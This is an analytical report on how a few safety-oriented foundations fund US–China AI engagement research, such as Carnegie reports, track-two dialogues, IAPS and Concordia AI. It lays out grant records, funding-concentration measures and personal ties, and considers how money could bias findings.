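# Philanthropic funding of US–China AI engagement research and the question of its independence

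## What engagement research is and how a funder could affect it

Engagement research includes studies and meetings that examine China's AI governance, partly to find or build grounds for cooperation with China. AI governance covers the laws, technical standards and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of the work starts from a worry about catastrophe, particularly loss of control, which is the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system. The United States and China build the most capable models, so people with this worry want to know how seriously Chinese officials and companies take it, and what the two countries might do about it together. Hawkish work, by contrast, favours limiting China's AI capability, for example through export controls on advanced chips, over cooperating with China.

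A few foundations pay for much of the engagement research that appears in the West. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving is a safety-oriented philanthropy, meaning a foundation or donor network whose AI grants aim mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Critics say that shared funders and a shared wish for cooperation bias the field's conclusions. People on both sides of that argument tend to conflate three questions that need separate evidence: who pays, whether payment changes conclusions, and whether the conclusions are correct.

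### Reports, dialogues and go-betweens

The most familiar products of engagement research are reports on Chinese AI policy for readers who do not know Chinese. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, publishes studies of how China regulates AI and advice on how the United States should respond. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) examined the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. At the time, there was little public reporting on the association.

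Other reports go beyond description and give advice. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a University of Oxford paper, recommends that the two governments discuss testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping models that have them away from non-state actors. It advises international industry groups to bring Chinese companies into their existing discussions or set up separate ones with them.

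Some writing on engagement supports both dialogue with China and export controls. In a commentary on the official talks, for example, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) favoured dialogue but rejected any bargain in which Washington eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Texts like this are hard to classify as either "hopeful" or "sceptical".

A track two dialogue is a policy meeting between unofficial participants from two countries. If officials attend in a private capacity, it is called track 1.5. Some of these meetings have little to do with catastrophic risk. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the eighth round of a series of off-the-record talks in which former officials, academics and business people discuss matters such as semiconductors. In August 2026, Chinese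 government agencies and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, took part in a track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing with AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

The Safe AI Forum focuses more on catastrophic risks. It runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where prominent scientists from China and the West discuss extreme risks and sign joint statements. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, writes guidance for organisers of such meetings. IAPS's *Topics for track IIs* notes that the statement from the Beijing round had some corporate signatories. This mattered because IAPS knew of fewer warnings about catastrophe from the heads of Chinese AI companies than from their American counterparts.

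Concordia AI, in Beijing, carries ideas into and out of China. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, its founder, Brian Tse, described it as an "independent social enterprise" that sits on national standards committees and advises government bodies, helps Chinese AI companies write safety frameworks, and convenes international forums. It also publishes in English about AI safety in China. When the two governments agreed in May 2026 to restart talks, Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarised what Chinese scholars had written that month. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred narrow exchanges on topics such as safety testing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not accept assessment schemes defined by the United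 States alone. The digest therefore included disagreement, but most of its readers could not check which essays Concordia had left out. This dependence on a few intermediaries is one reason their independence matters.

### Why foundations pay, and what changed in 2026

Governments and companies mostly leave this work to foundations. For the dialogues, part of the reason is that government funding would undermine them. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), an IAPS guide for organisers, recommends non-partisan funders so that nobody thinks a meeting is biased for or against either country. Discretion can also help while governments are still wary of each other. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the organisers of a long-running dialogue on AI and national security explained that they had kept quiet about it partly to help the two governments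 gain the confidence to deal directly.

Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, at talks led by a mediation group. But a company has little commercial reason to fund a public study of Chinese regulation that its rivals can read for free, and an American lab that financed contacts with Beijing would probably suffer political damage at home. A foundation that fears a global catastrophe has more reason to pay, because it thinks an accident in either country could harm everyone, and a report or a conference is cheap by comparison. This division of labour has exceptions, mainly on the Chinese side, where state-backed institutions joined the Geneva talks.

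For years this research had a small audience because there were hardly any official talks. The two governments met once on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment says the meeting achieved little, with the Americans bringing technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese bringing diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. But Concordia AI credits the meeting with an agreement later that year to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Both accounts agree that it was not a major breakthrough, and the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for the next two years.

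On September 20, 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that an AI dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Within a week the governments had agreed to set up a channel for such incidents, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). By November the plans included sharing methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump,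 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

This increased the harm a mistaken report could do. The alert channel is one example. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Engagement researchers offer judgements on questions such as whether anyone in Beijing would answer in an AI emergency. Washington may rely on a line that nobody answers if those judgements are too hopeful, or may not build one if they are too pessimistic.

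### Three senses of independence

When Tse calls Concordia independent, or a think tank says the same of itself, the word can mean at least three things.

An organisation can be called independent if its own people decide what a report says and whether to publish it, and no funder can edit, delay or veto it. This control over the text is the narrowest sense of independence and the easiest to write into a contract.

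Independence can also mean freedom from anticipated punishment. An analyst who controls every word may still expect to lose the next grant, an invitation or a colleague's goodwill over an unwelcome conclusion. That expectation can soften the report even if nobody has made a threat and the funder would have welcomed the criticism.

A third meaning of independence applies to a whole field rather than to a single report. A field is independent in this sense if its funding leaves room for the range of views that competent people hold. Personal ties between organisations matter here as well as grants. Fynn Heide, a co-author of the IAPS guide, was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. Tse is affiliated with the same centre, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng, who manages its work on track two dialogues, is an affiliate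 of another Oxford group, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Such ties are not improper, and they are usual in small specialist fields, but they make agreement among four such organisations weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected ones.

An organisation can be independent in one of these ways and not in another. A think tank whose contract guarantees its editorial independence may still employ analysts who are afraid of displeasing the funder. Even if every analyst in a field speaks freely, they may all hold similar views.

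### Four routes from money to findings

The crudest way for a funder to affect research is to tell the analyst what to conclude or ask for changes to a draft. This is easier with a project grant, which funds one named piece of work, than with general support, which an organisation may spend as it likes. Such direct instruction also tends to leave records. Grant agreements show whether the funder has a right of review, letters and emails show whether anyone used it, and comparing drafts with the published version shows what changed. Testimony from former staff would also help establish what happened.

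Self-censorship means withholding or softening a conclusion for fear of losing money, access or standing. It leaves little evidence. An investigator could survey analysts anonymously, compare what they say in private with what they publish, or compare an author's writing before and after a grant begins. Even a clear case of softening would not by itself show that the funder caused it, because other pressures act on the same people. Guest and colleagues note that ties to the state may limit what Chinese participants can say at a dialogue, and that Americans who attend risk their careers if outsiders think they are dealing improperly with an adversary. An analyst who needs visas and interviews in China has reasons to be tactful regardless of who funds the work. The guide also recommends that participants not reveal who said what. This confidentiality helps people speak freely in the room, but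 it makes it harder for outsiders to detect that they speak differently elsewhere.

Agenda setting is influence over which questions researchers study, rather than the answers they give. For example, the IAPS guide proposes dialogues about catastrophic failures of AI systems to do what their makers intend, and suggests that organisers may want to avoid military applications because talk of national security pushes people towards rivalry. This is sensible advice for running a productive meeting, but if a whole field followed it, researchers would learn more about the fears that Chinese and Western scientists share than about what the Chinese military plans to do with AI, even if every finding were accurate. Similarly, a study of promising topics for dialogue skips the question of whether dialogue has ever changed Chinese conduct. Guest and colleagues do include a chapter on how such meetings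 could backfire, so funding and sympathy have not entirely excluded that question. To find agenda setting, one would read funders' calls for proposals, count the topics of funded and unfunded work, and look for important questions that only unfunded researchers study.

The last way a funder could affect research is through selection, which requires no pressure on anyone. A selection effect arises when funders choose analysts who already hold a view, which tilts the body of research towards that view. Evidence of it can be found in what analysts published before their first grant and in the list of applicants the funder turned down. Selection also affects dialogues. The guide tells organisers to invite people who will engage constructively, which makes for a better meeting but makes any joint statement from it a poor measure of how many experts share its view.

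A funder can skew a literature just by choosing whom to support. Suppose there are 20 equally able analysts, 10 hopeful about China and 10 sceptical. A funder supports 6 of the hopeful and 2 of the sceptical, and each writes one report. The funded literature is then 75% hopeful, although the profession is evenly divided and nobody changed their mind. Interviews would not reveal any interference, because all eight analysts could truthfully say that the funder never changed their text and that they never held anything back.

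The harm depends on what happens to the other twelve, of whom 4 are hopeful and 8 sceptical. If they find money elsewhere and also write one report each, the literature will contain ten hopeful reports and ten sceptical ones. If they write only half as many, it will contain eight hopeful and six sceptical, or 57% hopeful. The hopeful share reaches the full 75% only if they write none. A funder's preferences therefore matter more when there are fewer other funders.

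A lopsided count is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the funder had picked eight of the 20 analysts at random, six or more would have been hopeful in 10,695 of the 125,970 possible draws, or about 8% of the time. That is unusual, but in a field this small an investigator would want to see several rounds of grants, or the rejected applications, before concluding that the funder favored hopeful analysts.

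### Bias and error

Research can be biased without being wrong, because bias describes how the research came about rather than whether it matches the world. Suppose that China keeps every safety commitment it makes, as the hopeful analysts in the example predicted. The funded literature would then have been right three times in four, compared with one in two for the profession as a whole, and the funder's tilt would have made it more accurate. A funder with the opposite preference would have produced a literature that was right one time in four. The funder may also have chosen hopeful analysts because it had looked at the evidence and found their case better. Most funders presumably believe they choose analysts this way.

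Six hopeful reports would be strong evidence if the six analysts had started undecided, but they are much weaker evidence if a funder picked analysts who were already hopeful. The reader therefore has to assess the arguments and Chinese documents behind each report, and cannot rely on how many reports agree.

The same applies to conflicts of interest, meaning financial or personal ties that could reasonably be expected to affect judgement, whether or not they do. An analyst's conflict of interest is a reason to check the work, but the check may find nothing wrong. Funders of hawkish work could use all four routes too. A correct forecast would not prove that a funder hadn't biased the field, since a funder can pressure its analysts and still be right about China.

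## Grant records and the concentration of funding

Public records can largely answer only one of the three questions, who pays. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, published short notices of its grants, with the recipient, the amount and a sentence or two on the purpose. Good Ventures posted its own notices for many of the same grants, so a grant listed under both names is a single grant.

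### Who has paid for engagement research

Open Philanthropy recommended $597,717 over two years for a project on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment. *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Good Ventures' notice of the follow-up grant, dates the first award to March 2022 and records another $443,732 in April 2025, also over two years. The two awards total $1,041,449, or about $260,000 per funded year, which might pay for two or three people in Washington. The second award came through a request for proposals on the responsible governance of AI, so the funder had set the theme before Carnegie applied. The first term ended about a year before the second began, so if the project continued in between, it had money left over or another source.

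The Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has drawn on more donors. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the forum's "work on AI policy". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave almost as much through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has two ways of choosing grants. In its main round, a panel of evaluators estimates how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $580,000 for the forum from that round.

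According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, the fund's other method is for Tallinn, two advisers and a few anonymous voters to discuss what they would like to support and then approach people without waiting for applications. In 2024 they gave $500,000 to the International Dialogues. This is closer to setting an agenda than answering an application would be, although the dialogues had already begun.

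A more conventional donor, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, has also paid for these meetings. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The foundation filed the later grant under democracy, rights and governance, a programme that covers much more than catastrophic AI risk.

IAPS, the think tank behind the guide for dialogue organisers, depends far more on one source. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a grant of $3,011,895 in January 2024 for salaries and running costs. Good Ventures added $828,049 that April and, a year later, $11,510,081 in general support over two years. IAPS also works on technical standards and the governance of computing power, so only part of this money can have gone to work on China.

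The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, promotes international cooperation on the most advanced AI. Good Ventures lists $1,461,194 in funding for it over two years. *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists earlier funding of $820,000 from the Future Fund and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by July 2022. The Future Fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the fund ended when FTX collapsed that November.

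The Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group on China and emerging technology, received $219,000 in Tallinn's 2024 round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists another $719,000 for the lab.

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that mostly does technical research on AI safety, acted as the Safe AI Forum's fiscal sponsor, meaning it received and administered money on the forum's behalf. FAR.AI's *2024 Year in Review* (2024) credits the forum's team with two International Dialogues that year. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI* records $2,160,000 in general support for FAR.AI from April 2024. Good Ventures also gave $1,800,000 that month for events and other efforts to build up the field, and $6,650,000 for the same programme in April 2025.

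| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Does the purpose name China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Carnegie Endowment | March 2022 | $597,717 | Sheehan's project on international AI governance | No |
| Good Ventures | Carnegie Endowment | April 2025 | $443,732 | International AI governance and frontier AI companies | No |
| Open Philanthropy | Safe AI Forum | Not given | $1,167,513 (two grants) | Work on AI policy | No |
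| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Safe AI Forum | 2024 | $580,000 | General support | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | International Dialogues | 2024 | $500,000 | General support | No |
| Packard Foundation | International Dialogues | 2025, 2026 | $300,000, $150,000 | The dialogues; core support | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Oxford China Policy Lab | 2024 | $219,000 | General support | Only in the recipient's name |
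| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Oxford China Policy Lab | 2025 | $719,000 | General support | Only in the recipient's name |
| Good Ventures | IAPS | January 2024 | $3,011,895 | Salaries and running costs | No |
| Good Ventures | IAPS | April 2024 | $828,049 | Salaries and running costs | No |
| Good Ventures | IAPS | April 2025 | $11,510,081 | General support | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | IAPS | 2024 | $183,000 | General support | No |
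| Survival and Flourishing Fund | IAPS | 2025 | $572,000 | General support | No |
| Good Ventures | Simon Institute | Not given | $1,461,194 | General support | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Simon Institute | 2024 | $364,000 | General support | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Simon Institute | 2025 | $400,000 | General support | No |
| Good Ventures | FAR.AI | April 2024 | $2,160,000 | General support | No |
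| Good Ventures | FAR.AI | April 2024 | $1,800,000 | Events and field-building | No |
| Good Ventures | FAR.AI | April 2025 | $6,650,000 | Events and field-building | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | FAR.AI | 2024 | $383,000 | General support | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | FAR.AI | 2025 | $919,000 | General support | No |

Among these grants, the word "China" appears only in the name of the Oxford lab, so a search for it would find $938,000 and miss the grants to Carnegie, the Safe AI Forum and IAPS. Many of the omissions occur because general support has no specific topic, but the Sheehan grants paid for a defined project by a China specialist, and their notices do not mention the country either. Requests for money can be more explicit about China. In Manifund's *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, the newsletter ChinaTalk asked for donations to explain Chinese debates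 on AI safety to English-speaking readers.

Some of Tallinn's 2025 funding consists of matching pledges, which he pays only as other donors give. These pledges make up $719,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000, $300,000 of the IAPS grant and $239,000 of the Oxford lab's. The list of funders is incomplete. Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences also fund AI work, and any grants they made to these recipients would lower the largest funder's share of the totals below.

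### How the denominator changes the answer

A January 2025 estimate put Good Ventures' share of all philanthropic funding for AI safety at over half. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant-seekers and donors, lists eleven funders, eight of which gave money in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave $400 million of their $554 million total, or 72%.

That percentage is rough because, by the digest's own account, many of its figures are guesses and some money appears in two rows. The digest leaves out any grants that Coefficient Giving has not made public, so the real share could be higher. It also leaves out governments, the safety teams inside AI companies and the Future of Life Institute, and including them would make the share smaller.

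For 2026, the digest forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Smaller funders bring the forecast total to $1.78 billion. Coefficient Giving's share falls to 56% even though its spending more than doubles.

The effective number of funders is a common measure of concentration that, unlike the largest funder's share, reflects how the rest of the money is divided. It equals 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …), where each *s* is one funder's share as a fraction. It is 2 for two equal funders and about 1.1 when one funder provides 95% of the money and another 5%. By this measure, AI safety philanthropy had 1.8 effective funders in 2025 and would have 2.6 in 2026 if the forecasts hold.

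The funders counted separately in those numbers are not entirely separate. Tallinn gave $1,222,000 to Longview Philanthropy in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's two channels. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a new grant programme called Lightcone Commons will start with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. An applicant who approaches several funders may therefore be seeking money from Tallinn or Moskovitz more than once.

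The same calculation for individual recipients, and for China work as a whole, gives very different results:

| Money counted | Largest funder's share | Funders | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety philanthropy, 2025 | 72% | 8 | 1.8 |
| AI safety philanthropy, 2026 forecast | 56% | 9 | 2.6 |
| IAPS | 95% | 2 | 1.1 |
| Simon Institute, without its grants up to 2022 | 66% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Safe AI Forum and its dialogues | 43% | 3 | 2.7 |
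| China work, narrow count | 47% | 3 | 2.4 |
| China work, broad count | 83% | 3 | 1.4 |

The figures for recipients cover only the grants listed earlier. Organisations might have other income, which would lower the shares. But a few missing grants would not close the gap between IAPS and the Safe AI Forum, because IAPS would need about $12 million from other donors before its largest funder's share fell to 55%.

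The narrow count of China work includes Sheehan's project, the Safe AI Forum with its dialogues, and the Oxford China Policy Lab. Together they received $4,676,962 in the recorded grants. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, supplied 47% of this, Tallinn 43% and Packard 10%. The first two therefore supplied 90% of the money, though neither supplied more than half.

The broad count adds all the listed money for IAPS and the Simon Institute, which raises the total to about $23 million and Open Philanthropy's share to 83%. Both figures are certainly too high, because the two organisations also do work unrelated to China. If a tenth of their money went to work on China, Open Philanthropy's share would be 60%. Nobody outside the two organisations knows the right fraction, and the share depends heavily on it. Accurate grant records could therefore be used to support both a critic's claim that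 one foundation pays for nearly all of this research and a defender's claim that it pays for less than half.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments from "a diverse group of leading organizations" and names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund. The announcement does not break down the total, so the number of funders reveals little about how concentrated the funding is.

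Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which copies Open Philanthropy's grant data, lists a $28,675,000 grant from September 2025. With the $6,650,000 from that April, this would bring Open Philanthropy's commitments that year to over $35 million, compared with $919,000 from Tallinn. The September figure deserves some caution because it comes from the copy rather than the funder's own page. If it is right, the "multi-funder support" came overwhelmingly from Open Philanthropy.

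By contrast, Carnegie is a large institution with an endowment. The Packard Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* alone lists $2,625,000 for it, two and a half times the sum of Open Philanthropy's two grants for Sheehan's project. The Packard money went to Carnegie's programmes on democracy, Africa, nuclear policy and similar subjects, including $200,000 for a study of AI's effects on democracy, but none was for Chinese AI policy. Open Philanthropy's grants are therefore a small part of Carnegie's income, but they could still be a large part of the funding for Sheehan's project.

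The right denominator depends on how the money may affect the research. For self-censorship, it is the budget that pays the analyst. Carnegie's president could absorb the loss of $220,000 a year more easily than the people whose salaries came out of it. For selection and agenda setting, the right denominator is all the money available for studying China and AI, including money from governments, universities and defence contractors. No public figure exists for that total. The 72% figure for AI safety philanthropy is a poor substitute because most of that money goes to other subjects, and China analysts also have funders that do not support AI safety.

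Independence also depends on the terms of a grant. IAPS gets most of its recorded money from one funder but can spend its largest grant as it likes. Carnegie depends less on that funder, but its grants pay for a specific project, so neither arrangement is clearly more independent.

### Concordia AI's income

Concordia AI, the Beijing go-between, is the hardest organisation to classify by funding. It says it takes no money from any government or political group. It has acknowledged consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said in 2024 that none of this business was connected with its report on AI safety in China. That statement includes no amounts or names of clients or donors, so readers cannot use it to calculate any single funder's share. Concordia AI is not among the published recipients of Tallinn's 2024 and 2025 rounds.

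Concordia AI's advisory fees create a different potential conflict of interest from that of a foundation grant. Concordia AI reports on how Chinese AI companies handle safety, and a company that pays for its advice has a stake in what Concordia AI writes.

Conditions in China make consulting an understandable choice. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Nick Corvino, who wrote in ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". He argues that the funding structure favours people inside established institutions and leaves commercial safety providers dependent on customers. This cannot be tested with the available statistics, which show that Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023 but do not separate out AI safety.

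Foreign foundations cannot easily fill the gap. According to EconoTimes, Chinese law requires a foreign non-profit either to register an office in the country or to file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, whose bank account must receive the money. A Western donor who wants research on Chinese AI safety will find it much simpler to pay someone in Oxford or Washington. That may be one reason the recorded grants go to Western organisations.

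### Funders and recipients outside the circle

The Packard Foundation is the clearest case of a dialogue funder from outside safety-oriented philanthropy, though it has some connection with the field as a partner in the AI Safety Fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund's other backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. FAR.AI, the Safe AI Forum's former sponsor, named the fund as one of five supporters, so American AI companies already fund FAR.AI indirectly.

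Tallinn's published lists for 2024 and 2025 do not include Brookings's dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security or the 2023 Geneva meetings led by the Shaikh Group. Their backers are not documented in the way the Safe AI Forum's are. Longterm Wiki's *Brookings Institution* does record an early Good Ventures grant to Brookings of $100,000 over two years for work on China and India, unrelated to AI. The grant was small, but it also gave Good Ventures regular access to the Brookings scholars. Good Ventures said that it would hold private briefings with them and expected much of what it learned there to stay unpublished.

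The safety-oriented funders have also supported organisations on or near the more hawkish side of the debate. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security work on AI governance* lists $4,816,710 over three years for a Washington defence and national security think tank whose analysts have argued for tighter controls on chips. That grant is slightly larger than the total for China work under the narrow count. Its stated purpose is AI policy and governance, so it is unclear, as with IAPS, how much of the money paid for work on China.

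Tallinn's choices are similarly varied. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,022,000 for the RAND Corporation's centre on technology and security, and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. In 2024 it gave $300,000 to the Center for AI Safety for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls.

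These grants are evidence against the simplest version of the critics' case, that the funders support only people who want to cooperate with China, but they don't rule out a selection effect. A funder could support both hawkish work on chips and optimistic work on dialogue, and still leave out analysts who think dialogue with Beijing is useless.

### Money from Anthropic

The concentration of funding may soon change because Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the company's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Many employees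 will become rich enough to make large gifts too, but most of their shares are locked up until the spring of 2027.

None of this money is certain to arrive. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) notes that Anthropic describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable in its filing. The founders' shares were worth about $99 billion at the last private price in October, which made the pledge worth $79 billion. A month later the pledge was worth $112 billion, and its value could fall just as fast. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) makes the same point about the company's new fund and its offer to match employees' gifts by up to three to one.

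Most of the money will presumably go to causes other than China research. Pollard describes global health and animal welfare charities that hope for a share, and says the donors' priorities remain uncertain. But the China field is small enough that even a tiny fraction would transform it. A thousandth of the founders' pledge is $112 million, about 24 times the narrow count of grants for China work. If the new donors give their money to the existing foundations, the field will grow but stay as concentrated as it is now. If they set up their own foundations, researchers whom Coefficient Giving turns down will have other funders to apply to.

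The new donors would have a financial interest in China policy that a donor whose fortune came from Facebook does not obviously have. Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, and limits on their supply of advanced chips hold them back. Anthropic shareholders therefore stand to gain when the US government keeps or tightens those limits, as much hawkish work recommends.

The donors' financial interest in engagement is more mixed. An alert channel for AI incidents would do Anthropic little harm, and shared methods for testing models might help it if they became a standard that its rivals had to meet. A deal that gave China more chips would hurt the company. A joint limit on the size of new models could slow Anthropic's growth, although it might also protect its lead. Overall, the donors have a financial reason to prefer hawkish conclusions, or narrow engagement that leaves chip controls alone.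 This is roughly the opposite of the bias that critics see in the current funding.

The donors might not act on this financial interest. They have shown some indifference to money by promising to give away 80% of their shares, and some of them fear an AI catastrophe more than a fall in the share price. Their interest would also shrink as they sold their shares, but a foundation given shares would keep the interest for as long as it held them.

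The present funders may also have a financial interest in American AI developers. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Moskovitz took part, as did the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic Ventures. These investors, or foundations connected with them, are four of the eight funders that gave money in 2025, according to the digest's table. Any of them who kept a stake shares the founders' interest in chip controls, while also paying for research that critics consider too friendly to China. The OpenAI Foundation, with its expected $250 million, has a comparable stake in another American developer. Critics who infer a funder's bias from its financial interests would have to explain why these donors support engagement.

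### Personal ties

The best-known link between the largest funder and a recipient is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and oversaw much of its grantmaking. In April 2024 he left to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he left because his work no longer involved much grantmaking. At Carnegie he planned to study which AI capabilities might lead to a global catastrophe, how to spot them early and how to protect against them.

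Karnofsky made the move between the two grants for Sheehan's project. He was still at Open Philanthropy when the first was awarded, and by the second he had joined Anthropic, whose president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. Nothing in the grant notices suggests that he was involved in the second award, and his subject at Carnegie was catastrophic risk in general, not China. Still, any of Sheehan's colleagues who wanted to criticise Open Philanthropy would have had one of its founders as a colleague for several months.

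Tallinn's fund also has ties to the field through its evaluators, who often work in it themselves. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has written in favour of cooperation with China on AI, leads a research programme at Cambridge that received $280,000 in the fund's 2024 round. He was one of the twelve evaluators in 2025, and his programme is not among that round's published recipients. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was an evaluator in both years, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists an unconditional gift of $200,000 to him from Tallinn in 2024. His part of the panel recommended most of the money that IAPS received in 2025.

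Insiders are useful on grant panels because they know which groups do good work. But a researcher who criticises a colleague's report may find that colleague, or one of the colleague's friends, on next year's panel.

Concordia AI does not appear in Tallinn's lists, but the two research groups with which its staff members Tse and Ng are affiliated have received money from the same funders. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI* lists a $2,995,207 grant from Open Philanthropy to the Centre for the Governance of AI in February 2025. In one round that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $756,000 for the Centre and $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. An affiliation may be unpaid, and no record shows that any of this money reached Beijing. But if Concordia AI published a harsh assessment of Western engagement research, it would be criticising work by its staff's associates,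 as well as the foundations that support them.

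## What funders and grantees say about aims, limits and pressure

Grant notices state a purpose in a sentence or two, too little to show what a funder hopes to achieve or how it picks grantees. Open Philanthropy has explained both in more detail elsewhere. Some people who gave out its money, sought it or avoided it have publicly given conflicting accounts of the experience.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted from its grants

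Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written shortly after the US election of November 2020, opens with a story about cooperation between rivals. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the future of its nuclear weapons. Those who wrote its report briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then introduced legislation that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

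Open Philanthropy added a footnote to keep readers from treating the story as a precedent for engagement with China, although supporters of engagement could cite it as a strong one. It said it offered the story only as an example of technology governance having a large effect, and was not suggesting that aggressive arms control for AI should be an urgent priority.

Its stated aim was to improve the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI", chiefly by reducing the risk of catastrophe. The term means software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It had no concrete list of intermediate goals, because it often could not tell whether reaching a goal would help or harm. For instance, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make AI safer, or it might give an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating.

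Open Philanthropy used a calculation to show why the risk of harm matters to a grantmaker. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. A second $1 million grant has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. The second grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but each unit of expected benefit costs twice as much.

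Dialogue with China might prevent an accident, or it might give Washington false confidence in Chinese promises. The effects of export controls are also uncertain, since they might slow a reckless competitor or make a cautious one less willing to talk. A funder that was consistently wary of work that might backfire would hesitate to support either.

In the 2020 statement, Open Philanthropy wanted governments to get better advice on "great power technology competition", which is the closest the statement comes to mentioning China. Four of the 37 grants it listed went to the Center for a New American Security, the defence think tank that later received a much larger award. The short labels on the list mention neither China nor dialogue.

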